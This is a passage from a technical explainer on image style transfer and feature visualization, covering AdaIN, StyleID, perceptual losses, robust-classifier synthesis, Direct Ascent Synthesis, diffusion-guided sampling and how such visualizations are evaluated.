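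The trained networks' pictures looked similar to those made by optimisation. People and animals stayed recognisable, but backgrounds were often badly warped. Johnson and colleagues suggest that VGG has features for people and animals because its training photographs contain them, so the content loss preserves these subjects better.

In *Texture Networks*, Ulyanov, Lebedev and colleagues (2016) trained a much smaller network that receives random noise along with the photograph. In tests on textures, it took about 20 milliseconds, while optimisation needed about 10 seconds to reach a comparable loss. Memory use fell from 1,100 to 170 megabytes. When the network stylised photographs, some styles came out clearly worse than with optimisation, and training on more than about 16 photographs made the results worse.

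A change to the normalisation layers solved much of this problem. Batch normalisation rescales each channel using its mean and standard deviation over a whole batch of images. In *Improved Texture Networks*, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) computed these statistics separately for each image and called the method instance normalisation. They argued that a stylised picture should take its contrast from the painting, so the network should discard the photograph's contrast.

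One test of output quality used the networks' images as starting points for ordinary optimisation. Further optimisation changed the images only slightly when the network used instance normalisation, but much more when it used batch normalisation. Instance normalisation therefore brought the network's output closer to what optimisation would have produced.

### Any style in one pass

Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, doubted that contrast was the whole explanation. They gave all the training photographs the same contrast, and instance normalisation still helped just as much. When they instead converted all the photographs to the same style before training, most of the advantage of instance normalisation disappeared. They concluded that it removes the photograph's own style.

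If resetting the means and standard deviations removes one style, setting them to a painting's values should add another. Adaptive instance normalisation, or AdaIN, does this separately for each channel:

AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

Here x is the channel's activations for the photograph, y is its activations for the painting, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all positions.

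Suppose a channel's activations are (0, 2, 3, 4, 6) for the photograph and (6, 6, 6, 6, 16) for the painting. The photograph's mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 2, while the painting's are 8 and 4. AdaIN subtracts 3, multiplies by 4/2 and adds 8, which gives (2, 6, 8, 10, 14). The strongest activation is still in the last position, so the result keeps the photograph's layout, but it loses the painting's pattern of four equal values and one much larger one.

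Huang and Belongie used the first layers of VGG-19 to compute the activations of a photograph and a painting, applied AdaIN, and trained a decoder to turn the result into a picture. The training set had roughly 80,000 photographs and 80,000 paintings. One loss term compared the output's activations with the AdaIN result, and another compared the means and standard deviations of the output's activations with those of the painting's in four layers. AdaIN has no trained weights, so a new painting requires no further training.

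The user can also adjust the strength of the style afterwards by mixing the original and adjusted activations. An equal mix in the example would be (1, 4, 5.5, 7, 10).

Huang and Belongie timed several methods on the same graphics processor. The times below are in seconds and exclude processing the painting, which is needed only once per style.

| Method | 256 × 256 pixels | 512 × 512 pixels | Styles |
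|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation, 500 steps | 14.17 | 46.75 | Any |
| One network per style | 0.011 | 0.038 | 1 |
| One network with stored styles | 0.011 | 0.038 | 32 |
| AdaIN | 0.018 | 0.065 | Any |

Dumoulin and colleagues' 32-style network uses the same filters for every style but stores a separate scale and shift for each channel in each style. The phone app in *Optimization and Mobile Deployment for Anthropocene Neural Style Transfer* still uses a network based on this design. The app sends the photograph to a server, where the network returns a high-resolution result in three to five seconds.

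AdaIN gives up some quality for its flexibility. Its content and style losses were slightly higher than those of a network trained for a single style, and its style loss was about what optimisation reaches after 50 to 100 steps. Huang and Belongie describe this as a trade-off between speed, flexibility and quality.

### Perceptual losses

Johnson and colleagues also applied the content loss to enlarging small photographs. The usual training loss for this task was the squared difference between pixels, which penalises fine detail that is slightly out of place. For example, if the correct row of pixels is (0, 1, 0, 1) and a network outputs the same stripes shifted by one pixel, the mean squared error is 1. A plain grey row of 0.5 has an error of only 0.25, although it has no stripes. A network that can't determine exactly where the detail belongs can therefore lower its loss by blurring.

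"Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution" compares identical networks trained with either the pixel loss or the content loss from an early layer of VGG-16. The content loss gave sharper edges and details such as individual eyelashes, but it also added a faint cross-hatch pattern and scored worse on PSNR. PSNR is a standard measure based on pixel error, so it was bound to favour the network trained with the pixel loss, and the comparison rests mainly on how the pictures look.

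Johnson and colleagues called losses of this type perceptual losses, and VGG features soon became a common training signal for networks that generate images. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) collected human judgements of which images look similar and found that VGG features predicted them much better than earlier measures did. This also held for features from other architectures and from networks trained without labels.

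The resulting measure is LPIPS, for learned perceptual image patch similarity. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) writes it as

LPIPS(x, y) = Σ_l Σ_i w_li · MSE(x̂_li, ŷ_li)

Here x̂_li is the normalised feature map of channel i in layer l for image x, and MSE is the mean squared difference over all positions. The weights w_li are learned from human judgements. LPIPS is close to a content loss summed over several layers, with more weight on the channels that matter to people. Because it compares activations at the same positions, researchers now use it to measure how much of a photograph style transfer preserves.

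### Style transfer with diffusion models

Many recent methods use a diffusion model already trained to generate images, without training any network for style transfer. *Style Injection in Diffusion* (Chung, Hyun and Heo, 2023) describes a much-copied example, StyleID, which is built on Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and removes noise from the latent in steps.

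StyleID changes the model's self-attention layers, which let every position in an image use information from every other. Each position has three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The layer takes the dot product of a position's query with every key, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the values. StyleID takes the keys and values from the painting, so each part of the photograph receives a mixture of the painting's values, mostly from places whose keys match its query.

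Kulkarni describes the full procedure:

1. Run the denoising backwards for both images, in 50 steps, until they become noise. At every step, store the photograph's queries and the painting's keys and values.
2. Apply AdaIN to the photograph's noise, so that each channel has the mean and standard deviation of the painting's noise.
3. Remove the noise again in 50 steps. In layers 6 to 11 of the decoder, replace the keys and values with those stored from the painting.
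4. In the same layers, replace each query with γ times the photograph's stored query plus 1 − γ times the current one. The default γ is 0.75, and a higher value preserves more of the photograph.
5. Multiply the dot products by 1.5 before the softmax, because queries and keys from different images match less closely.
6. Convert the finished latent into an image.

The multiplication concentrates each position's weights on the places in the painting with the largest dot products. If two places have dot products of 2 and 0 with a query, their weights are 88% and 12%. Multiplying the dot products by 1.5 changes the weights to 95% and 5%. None of the steps computes a loss or a gradient.

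### What the benchmark scores mean

The usual benchmark combines 20 photographs with 40 paintings, which gives 800 images. FID compares the whole set of results with the paintings, and LPIPS compares each result with its photograph. A combined score, ArtFID, equals (1 + LPIPS)(1 + FID), and lower is better for all three.

Kulkarni tried lowering γ gradually from 0.75 to 0.375 during denoising, so that the photograph would have more influence in the early steps, which set the layout. He also tried adding a depth map of the photograph as a guide to its layout.

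| Method | ArtFID | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaIN | 30.933 | 18.242 | 0.608 |
| StyleID, γ = 0.75 | 28.801 | 18.131 | 0.505 |
| StyleID, γ = 0.50 | 27.430 | 16.572 | 0.561 |
| StyleID, γ falling along a cosine curve | 26.976 | 16.124 | 0.575 |
| The same with a depth map | 27.052 | 16.342 | 0.560 |

With its default setting, StyleID matches the paintings hardly better than AdaIN, but it preserves the photograph better. The falling γ gives the best ArtFID but loses much of that advantage. A constant γ of 0.50 gives about three quarters of the same improvement over the default, so the schedule itself contributes little. Adding the depth map improves both FID and LPIPS over the constant setting, but only slightly. Kulkarni took the scores of earlier methods from other papers and did not ask people to judge the pictures.

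The ranking of the methods also depends on the test images. In *CoCoDiff*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) ran their own comparison with 30 photographs and 30 paintings, and AdaIN had a better ArtFID (31.7) than StyleID (34.4). A difference of one or two points on a single benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

### Positions that carry over from the painting

The exchange of keys and values has a flaw that these scores do not reflect. In *StyleID++*, Xie and Kitahara (2026) swapped the top and bottom halves of a painting and ran the transfer again on the same photograph. The colours in the result moved with the swapped halves, whereas ideally each part of the photograph would have drawn on the same brushwork as before, even though that brushwork had moved. The model matches places partly by their coordinates, which makes sense within one image but not between two unrelated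 ones.

They found this in SDXL, a mainly convolutional diffusion model, and in FLUX, a transformer. FLUX encodes positions explicitly in its queries and keys. In SDXL, the positional information comes from the zeros that convolutional layers add around the edges of their feature maps. Gatys and colleagues had suspected this zero padding when a yellow box kept its place in their synthesised textures.

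Xie and Kitahara measured how much the attention weights changed after a swap, after accounting for the new positions. A score of zero means the weights moved exactly with the painting's content. SDXL scored 0.51 with zeros around the edges, about 0.13 with copied or mirrored edge values, and 0 when the edges wrapped around, so that the left side continued from the right. In FLUX, removing the position codes only when comparing the two images lowered the score from 0.57 to 0.07.

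The perfect score for SDXL is less impressive than it looks because it follows almost automatically from wrapping the edges around. With wrapped edges, swapping the painting's halves is the same as shifting it by half its height, and a convolutional network with such edges treats shifted images alike. On unaltered paintings, the correlation between a position in the photograph and the positions it drew on fell only from 0.80 to 0.38. Some of the remaining correlation may be legitimate, since the sky is usually at the top of both pictures.

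Removing the position information meant that neighbouring parts of a wall or a sky could draw on unrelated parts of the painting and become blotchy. Xie and Kitahara therefore made parts of the photograph that attend strongly to each other more likely to draw on compatible parts of the painting. Together, the two changes improved ArtFID from 22.5 to 20.9 on SDXL and from 31.2 to 26.3 on FLUX. Twenty people who rated 30 pairs of images from 1 to 5 gave the method an average of 4.08 overall, compared with 3.65 for StyleID.

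These ArtFID scores come from 2,060 images made with 103 paintings, so they are not comparable with those in the table above. Even within this larger test, the scores for two older methods, DiffStyle and InST, are the same as on the 800-image benchmark and were probably copied from it.

### Where Gram matrices remain

Gram matrices are still used in style transfer, although StyleID does without them. The phone app's network learned its styles from a Gram loss. In *CoCoDiff*, Nie and colleagues use a program that repeatedly finds matching places in the two images and inserts features from the painting. After each round, it decides whether to stop by comparing the result's Gram matrices with the painting's and its edges with the photograph's. Using both comparisons instead of neither lowered FID from 26.5 to 18.4.

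The simpler statistics behind AdaIN are at least as common in this recent work. StyleID applies them to the starting noise, and Nie and colleagues use them to match the painting's tones. Without this tone matching, their FID rose from 18.4 to 20.5 and their LPIPS from 0.55 to 0.76. In *3D Multi-View Stylization with Pose-Free Correspondences Matching for Robust 3D Geometry Preservation*, Bose (2026) trains a network to stylise many views of one scene, with a style loss based on the means and standard deviations of VGG-19's channels. Extra losses keep the views consistent enough for software to reconstruct the scene in 3D.

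### Stylised images as test and training data

Style transfer can also separate an object's shape from its texture, which nearly always occur together in photographs. A cat normally has both the shape and the fur of a cat, so a classifier's correct answer doesn't show which it used. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer to make images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, and tested networks and people on them.

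In their best-known example, the image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, followed by "indri", a kind of lemur, at 26.4% and "black swan" at 9.6%, leaving almost nothing for any kind of cat. For a picture of elephant skin alone, the probability of "Indian elephant" was 81.4%. Across the whole experiment, networks trained on ImageNet strongly favoured texture, while people went by shape.

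The test images might have favoured texture. Style transfer copies the statistics that a network trained on ImageNet computes from a texture, and Gatys and colleagues had found that these statistics alone are nearly enough to identify an object. The cat's shape may have survived less completely than the texture. But people recognised the shapes in the same images, so the shape information was still available to a network that relied on it.

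Geirhos and colleagues then trained the same architecture, ResNet-50, on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which the photographs are stylised with unrelated textures but keep their labels. Texture no longer helps to predict the label, so the network has to use shape. ResNet-50 learned to classify by shape, so its preference for texture came from the training data and not from an inability to represent shapes.

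A dataset of this size depends on fast style transfer. Optimisation takes 14.17 seconds per photograph, so one processor would need about 200 days to stylise 1.2 million photographs. AdaIN takes 0.027 seconds per photograph, including the time to process a new painting, and would need about nine hours.

Researchers are still trying to make convolutional networks rely more on shape. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026), for example, does this by changing their pooling layers. For newer architectures, the feature visualizations by Ramtoula and colleagues offer only indirect evidence. Whether later neurons in their vision transformers seemed to respond to textures depended on the training, but a network can contain many texture neurons and still base its final decision on shape.

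## Generating images by steering with a recognition model

All the fast methods of style transfer depend on a network trained to produce images. Feature visualization might make such a network unnecessary by following the gradient of a class score, but with an ordinary classifier this produces noise. Researchers can therefore roughly judge how much of an image generator a recognition network already contains by what they have to add to get recognisable pictures.

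### Robust classifiers

One option is to keep plain gradient steps on the pixels and change only how the classifier learns. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, did this with a ResNet-50, without a regulariser or a second network. Ordinary training lowers the loss L(x, y) for each image x and its label y. Adversarially robust training lowers the worst loss that any small change δ to the image can cause:

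average over (x, y) of max_δ L(x + δ, y)

At every step, the program first looks for the change to an image, within a size limit, that most increases the loss. It then adjusts the model's weights to classify the altered image correctly.

Suppose one measurement of an image is always 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, and another is usually near 2 for cats and −2 for dogs but is sometimes wrong. Ordinary training favours the first measurement because it is always right. But if δ can lower either measurement by 0.2, the first falls from 0.1 to −0.1 on a picture of a cat, which is the value for a dog, while the second typically falls only from about 2 to 1.8. Robust training therefore favours the second. The resulting classifier makes more mistakes on unaltered photographs, but raising its cat score requires a change large enough for people to notice.

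To generate an image of class y, the program does the following:

1. Draw a random starting image from a normal distribution with the same pixel averages and covariances as the training photographs of class y.
2. Change the pixels by a small step that lowers the loss for label y.
3. If the image is now further than a distance ε from the starting image, pull it back to that distance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

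The random start makes every picture different. It also carries some information from the photographs, such as the typical colours of the class, so not everything in the result comes from the classifier.

Santurkar and colleagues compared their images with those of BigGAN, a leading generator at the time. BigGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images while a second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from photographs. The Inception Score in the table is high when a separate classifier classifies each image with high confidence and the predicted classes vary across the images.

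| Images | Inception Score, ImageNet | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 331.9 | 11.2 |
| BigGAN | 233.1 | 9.22 |
| Robust classifier | 259.0 | 7.5 |

On ImageNet the robust classifier beats BigGAN on Inception Score, but its FID is much worse, at 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often affect other networks too. The separate classifier used to compute the Inception Score is therefore confident about them, which raises the score. FID is the better evidence here, and by that measure the robust classifier is far from a complete generator. Still, a network that labels only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly can produce recognisable images of its classes.

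The same classifier can fill in a missing part of a photograph. The program raises the score of the correct class while penalising changes to the intact area. If it raises a single activation instead of the class score, it becomes a paint tool that adds grass or sky to a chosen region. This is feature visualization with a penalty for changing the rest of the image. The classifier can also sharpen enlarged photographs, though PSNR rose only from 21.30 with standard interpolation to 21.53.

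This method works only if the classifier has learned the relevant features. Santurkar and colleagues had difficulty with some robust classifiers trained to tell horses from zebras, and they warn that a classifier can solve such an easy task by relying on backgrounds. The images also reflect the robust network's features, so they don't explain an ordinary classifier, whose features may be quite different.

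### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Changing the parameterisation instead leaves the recognition network as it is. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, generated pictures from text with ordinary CLIP models by writing the image as a sum of layers:

I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ_r resize(P_r))

Each P_r is a small image r pixels square, with r running from 1 to 224. The function "resize" enlarges it to full size, and tanh keeps the final pixel values between 0 and 1. The program then works as follows:

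1. Convert the prompt into a vector with each of three CLIP models.
2. Add up the layers to make the image.
3. Make 32 copies, each shifted at random by up to 56 pixels in each direction and covered with random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between each copy and the prompt in each CLIP model, and average the gradients.
5. Update all the layers at once by gradient descent with a step size of 0.2, and go back to step 2. Stop after 100 steps.

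To leave room for the shifts, the program works on a canvas 336 pixels square and keeps the central 224.

A row of four pixels shows why the layers help. In this example, which leaves out the tanh, the row is the sum of three layers that have one, two and four values. Each value in a coarse layer affects several pixels, so it receives the sum of their gradients. The table shows how far one step of size 1 moves the first pixel.

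| Gradient on the four pixels | From the one-value layer | From the two-value layer | From the four-value layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An overall change in brightness builds up seven times as fast as alternating noise, although the pixel gradients are the same size. This is preconditioning again, with layers in place of scaled Fourier coefficients. The layers slow noise down but don't rule it out, since the finest one can represent any image. Stopping after 100 steps may therefore help keep the pictures clean.

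Fort and Whitaker removed parts of the method to see what each contributes. Optimising the pixels directly gave adversarial noise. Using the three models, random shifts and added noise produced some structure but no coherent picture, and only the full method, which also uses the layers, produced a natural-looking one. They report that neither the layers nor the random changes are enough alone, but that one CLIP model works nearly as well as three.

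They also plotted the spectrum of a generated image and found that its power falls roughly as one over the frequency squared, as it does in photographs. The layers are already biased towards low frequencies, so this is better evidence about the parameterisation than about what CLIP has learned. Random noise can also easily be given this spectrum, which makes it look like clouds, so an image can have a natural spectrum without any content.

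CLIP also gives a high score to a picture with the words of the prompt written in it, so for some prompts Fort and Whitaker subtracted 0.3 times the similarity to "Optical Character Recognition". They also subtracted the similarity to "multiple exposure", with the same weight, to avoid overlapping images, and added a term for high-quality computer graphics.

The target can be the vector of an image instead of a prompt. CLIP reduces a photograph to 512 numbers, and optimising an image to match these recovers the main objects, the general layout and much of the style. Optimising a photograph towards the vector of a painting gives a form of style transfer without a Gram matrix, but also copies some of the painting's content. Fort and Whitaker also used the original losses of Gatys and colleagues, changing only the representation of the image from pixels to layers. They found that this took fewer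 steps and gave more pleasing results with less fine noise, but call the comparison somewhat subjective.

The evidence for image quality is a set of example pictures. Fort and Whitaker report no FID or Inception Score, no human ratings, and no test of whether an independent model would match the pictures to their prompts, so the method's image quality can't be compared quantitatively with that of a GAN or a diffusion model. They conclude that every recognition model contains the seeds of a generator, but some CLIP models worked particularly badly for no obvious reason.

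### Generator networks as priors

A trained generator gives much more help. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, searched for the input code of a generator G instead of searching for pixels. To visualise unit h of a network Φ, they maximised

Φ_h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

over the code y, with λ = 0.005. Every picture is then one that the generator can draw.

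The generator had learned to rebuild ImageNet photographs from their activations in CaffeNet, an eight-layer network. Training pushed each rebuilt image to match the original's pixels, to produce similar activations in a comparison network, and to be indistinguishable from a photograph to a discriminator. The code is therefore a list of activations. Nguyen and colleagues kept each entry between zero and three standard deviations, which improved the pictures substantially.

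Codes from CaffeNet's first fully connected layer worked best. Codes from convolutional layers produced images with repeated fragments, probably because each entry affects only a small area and nothing coordinates the areas. In a fully connected layer, every entry can depend on the whole image, so the code can represent the number and positions of objects.

The pictures were the most realistic of their time, but their quality depended on how closely the studied network resembled CaffeNet. The generator worked well for a network of nearly the same design trained to recognise places, less well for GoogLeNet, and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the generator works best with its own encoder, or that gradients weaken in deeper networks. The first explanation would make networks harder to compare, because a poor picture could result from a poor match with the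 generator instead of an unclear feature. The generator also produced poor images of faces, so the pictures for units that respond to faces were less clear than they should have been.

Nguyen and colleagues tried many settings and found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its picture was. Achieving high activation and producing a recognisable picture are separate problems, and the generator mainly solves the second.

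CLIP made it possible to steer a generator with text. According to Fort and Whitaker, open-source developers began to optimise the codes of GANs so that CLIP would match the output to a prompt. VQGAN-CLIP became widely used for creating and editing pictures. The program looks for the code z that maximises cos(CLIP(G(z)), t), where G is the generator and t is the vector of the prompt. Early users found that using randomly altered copies of the image improved the results and made the search more stable. Direct Ascent Synthesis has the same objective and also uses altered copies, but has no generator. Running both methods on the same prompts would show what the generator adds, but Fort and Whitaker did not do this.

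### The distribution these methods approximate

Priors of every kind serve the same purpose, which is to raise an activation while keeping the image plausible. The result by Zhou and colleagues mentioned earlier, that the best compromise weights natural images by an exponential of the activation, has a short proof. As before, p(x) is the probability of image x among natural images and s(x) is its activation. The aim is a distribution q whose images have an average activation of m and otherwise differ from natural images as little as possible. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference:

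KL(q‖p) = average over q of [log q(x) − log p(x)]

It is zero if q and p are identical and positive otherwise. Now define

q_b(x) = p(x) · exp(b · s(x)) / Z(b)

where Z(b) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives log p(x) = log q_b(x) − b · s(x) + log Z(b). Substituting this into the divergence gives

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_b) + b · m − log Z(b)

for any q with average activation m. The last two terms are the same for all such distributions. The first is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals q_b. So if b is set to give q_b an average activation of m, then q_b is the closest distribution to p, and the only one that is this close. Such a b exists for any m within the range that q_b can reach, because the average activation of q_b rises steadily with b.

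As an example, suppose a unit responds to birds and there are only three kinds of image.

| Kind of image | Activation | Share of natural images | Share with b = 1 | Share with b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bird | 0 | 90% | 42.6% | 2.5% |
| Distant bird | 2 | 9% | 31.5% | 13.8% |
| Close-up of a bird | 4 | 1% | 25.9% | 83.7% |
| Average activation | | 0.22 | 1.66 | 3.62 |

Searching a dataset for images with an activation above 3 would keep only the close-ups. The weighted distribution shifts gradually towards close-ups and still includes images with weaker activations.

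The most probable image under q_b is the one with the highest value of log p(x) + b · s(x). Dividing by b shows that this is the same as maximising

s(x) − λR(x), with R(x) = −log p(x) and λ = 1/b

This is feature visualization with a regulariser. Hand-made penalties such as total variation are rough substitutes for −log p(x). The table also shows how the most probable image can differ from a typical one. With b = 1, the most probable kind of image contains no bird, although 57% of the images contain one.

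The formula also shows that a classifier provides only one of the two factors needed to generate natural images of a class. If s(x) is the logarithm of the probability that image x belongs to class k, and b is 1, then q_b is proportional to p(x) times this probability, so by Bayes' rule q_b is the distribution of natural images of class k. A classifier learns the class probability, but learning to tell geese from swans doesn't directly require estimating p(x), how likely an image is. This would explain why the robust classifier's images contained strong evidence of their class but had a poor FID.

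### Sampling with a diffusion model

A diffusion model can supply the missing factor, because the gradient of log q_b(x) is the sum of two parts:

∇ log p(x) + b · ∇s(x)

The diffusion model estimates the first part as it removes noise, and the network under study provides the second. When s(x) is the logarithm of a class probability, the method is called classifier guidance.

Zhou and colleagues use the activation of an internal feature for s(x) and call their method EnergyDPS. Recognition networks expect clean images, while the images inside a diffusion model are noisy until the end, so the program uses a prediction of the clean image:

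1. Start from pure noise.
2. Use the diffusion model to predict the finished image from the current noisy one.
3. Take the usual denoising step.
4. Compute the feature's activation for the predicted image, backpropagate it to the noisy image, and add b times this gradient, multiplied by a step size.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no noise is left.

The result follows q_b only approximately. The exact correction at each noise level depends on an unknown noisy version of q_b, so the program approximates this correction with the gradient from the predicted image. The program also switches the guidance off whenever the activation exceeds a preset limit.

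They tested it on features from one layer of DINOv3. To find these features, they trained a variant of a sparse autoencoder on activations from a million ImageNet photographs. The diffusion model was also trained on ImageNet. This is the comparison in which MACO did poorly, and it also included DiffExplainer, which optimises the prompt of a text-to-image diffusion model. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of how good an image looks. The four people and two AI models used the same scale from 1 to 4.

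| Method | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Four people | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 0.423 | 4.49 | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 | 48 |
| DiffExplainer | 0.326 | 6.75 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 | 217 |
| EnergyDPS | 0.579 | 6.78 | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 | 96 |

All four people gave EnergyDPS the highest score, but they disagreed about the size of its lead. One gave it 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave it 3.57 and MACO 1.02. The individual scores don't quite average to the published figures, but EnergyDPS is well ahead either way. In a later layer of DINOv3, its lead over MACO nearly disappeared on QualiCLIP (0.428 against 0.427) but remained large on NRQM.

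The results depended on the target as well as the method. When Zhou and colleagues used EnergyDPS on 100 single neurons, GPT-5.4 identified a clear shared concept for 28% of them, compared with 74% of the autoencoder features.

Sampling images at several activation levels can reveal weaker responses that a single optimised image would hide. For one feature, images with low activations showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court. As the activation rose, a tennis ball appeared and the surroundings became more varied. An image optimised for maximum activation would have suggested that the feature was a ball detector, without showing its weaker response to the court.

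### Steering through words

DiffExplainer and its successor DEXTER act on the diffusion model's prompt and leave the denoising steps alone. DiffExplainer optimises a few vectors that take the place of words but need not correspond to any. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, restricted the search to real words, so that the prompt itself would be part of the explanation. Their program does the following:

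1. Take a sentence that begins "a picture of a" and has blanks for one or more words.
2. Put an adjustable vector in front of it, and let BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, choose a word for each blank.
3. Give the completed sentence to Stable Diffusion, which makes an image in four steps.
4. Run the classifier on the image and compute a loss that falls as the target's activation or probability rises.
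5. Backpropagate through the classifier, the image generator and BERT, and change only the vector.

Choosing a word normally blocks the gradient, so the program uses the Gumbel-softmax, a form of random choice that lets the gradient through. The gradient was still too weak to be much use after such a long path, so Carnemolla and colleagues added a second loss, which favours the words that have produced the best results so far.

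They tested the prompts on 30 ImageNet classes and a robust ResNet-50 classifier. For half of the classes, the classifier's five main features all concerned incidental things such as the background, and for the other half they all concerned the object. Stable Diffusion made 100 images from each prompt, and the table shows the share of images that the classifier assigned to the intended class.

| Prompt | Classes with incidental features | Classes with object features |
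|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1% | 86.4% |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2% | 78.5% |
| Caption from DiffExplainer | 33.2% | 47.7% |
| DEXTER | 63.0% | 87.9% |

DEXTER helps most where the classifier relies on context. For the other classes, typing the class name works almost as well. Without the second loss, DEXTER's average share fell from about 75% to 12%, so the classifier's gradient alone is not enough to find good prompts.

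The words can directly reveal a classifier's bias. Carnemolla and colleagues used a dataset in which most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds near water. For a classifier trained on it, the program chose words for the background rather than the bird, with "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds. For a classifier of blond hair, the words included "woman" and "girl".

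They then used the words to sort the training photographs into groups and trained new classifiers to do well on the worst group. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 47.7% with ordinary training to 91.3% for hair colour, and from 62.6% to 90.5% for birds. Methods that look for biases in the photographs themselves reached 90.4% for hair colour and 92.4% for birds. This is good evidence that the words describe something real about the classifiers, because using them in training fixed most of the problem.

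DEXTER can also write a report on whether the classifier is biased. One language model captions 50 of the images, and a second summarises the captions and makes the judgement. In one test, Carnemolla and colleagues trained a classifier on data with too many men among the people in their twenties. The report correctly included the excess of men, but only after doubtful claims about skin tone and idealised faces, which the researchers had not altered.

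To check the reports, they took the main visual cue from each one and added it to a prompt with the class name. The share of images that the classifier assigned to the class rose from 64.7% to 81.1%, with increases in 20 of the 30 classes. The biggest fall was 17 percentage points, for "rifle", where the cue was people in dark clothing. The overall rise doesn't necessarily mean the classifier relies on the cues. For "space bar", which went from 6% to 57%, the cue may simply have clarified the prompt, so that Stable Diffusion generated part of a keyboard.

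A more basic limit of prompts is that there may be none that describes a feature well. In that case, the images are much further from natural images than they need to be. By the identity in the derivation, any distribution q with the right average activation is further from natural images than q_b is, by exactly KL(q‖q_b). Zhou and colleagues tried DEXTER on a DINOv3 feature that seemed to respond to wing-like shapes. DEXTER's best image reached an activation of 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. This was only one feature, but the result supports the view that prompts work better for classes, which have names, than for features inside a network.

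### Which details come from the network

A strong prior makes it harder to tell what the network contributed. If two images produce the same activation, then

q_b(x₁) / q_b(x₂) = p(x₁) / p(x₂)

so the choice between them depends entirely on the prior. The network decides how much activation an image gets, and the prior decides everything that doesn't affect it.

Even perfect sampling can therefore be misleading. Suppose a feature activates at 4 for any image with a beak and 0 for all others. Beaks appear in 1% of photographs, and 80% of those also show grass, compared with 10% of the rest. Without guidance, 11% of samples contain grass. With b = 2, about 97% contain a beak and 78% contain grass, although grass has no effect on the feature's activation. An accurate model of natural images therefore brings back the correlations that optimisation was meant to remove, as VITAL's reference photographs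 do.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that if an image made for a lawn mower unit contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass. The example above weakens that argument when a generator draws the image, because the generator has also learned from photographs of lawn mowers on grass. They maintain that the overall structure of their pictures comes from the network under study, but even if that is right, a particular detail could still come from the generator.

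Zhou and colleagues guided a diffusion model with both a DINOv3 feature and CLIP's similarity to a description of a great white shark. As they increased the weight on the description, the pictures changed completely, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. A high activation therefore does not prove that the feature is responsible for what an image shows.

They also replaced the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces. QualiCLIP fell from 0.579 to 0.479, and NRQM hardly changed. Both scores measure how the images look, so they don't show whether people would have named the same concepts with either model, which is what matters for an explanation.

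Carnemolla and colleagues tested for outside influence by starting the search from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The final prompts worked as well as before, averaging 76.8% compared with 75.4% originally. This shows that the search can recover from a bad start. The test doesn't rule out that Stable Diffusion adds certain details to every picture of a tiger, which would appear in the captions and then in the report.

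Weak priors have the opposite problem. They add little of their own, but people usually can't interpret the pictures they produce. Direct Ascent Synthesis lies between the extremes, since its layers favour broad shapes but contain no information about lawn mowers or grass. Any grass in its pictures would have to come from the CLIP models or the prompt. Grass in a diffusion model's picture could come from the diffusion model itself, so it needs a further test, such as removing the grass and measuring the activation again.

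## Judging whether a visualization explains the network

Three separate questions apply to any feature visualization, and a good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others.

| Question | How to answer it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the image activate the unit? | Run it through the network and compare its activation with those of photographs | A prompt-based image reached 1.4 on a DINOv3 feature that other methods raised to about 15 |
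| Can people read it? | Ask people to rate or describe it | A channel in Stable Diffusion went far above its normal range, but the picture was noise |
| Does it predict what the unit does on natural images? | Ask people to predict activations for new photographs | A picture for a beak feature contains grass, so people expect the feature to respond to lawns |

Most of the human ratings in earlier sections measure how readable the visualizations are. Zhou and colleagues asked raters how clearly a set of images showed a shared concept, but did not ask them to predict how the feature would respond to a new photograph. Prediction is closer to what people usually mean by an explanation, because someone who understands a feature should be able to say how it will respond to a new image.

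*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, defines a measure of this called explanation utility:

utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

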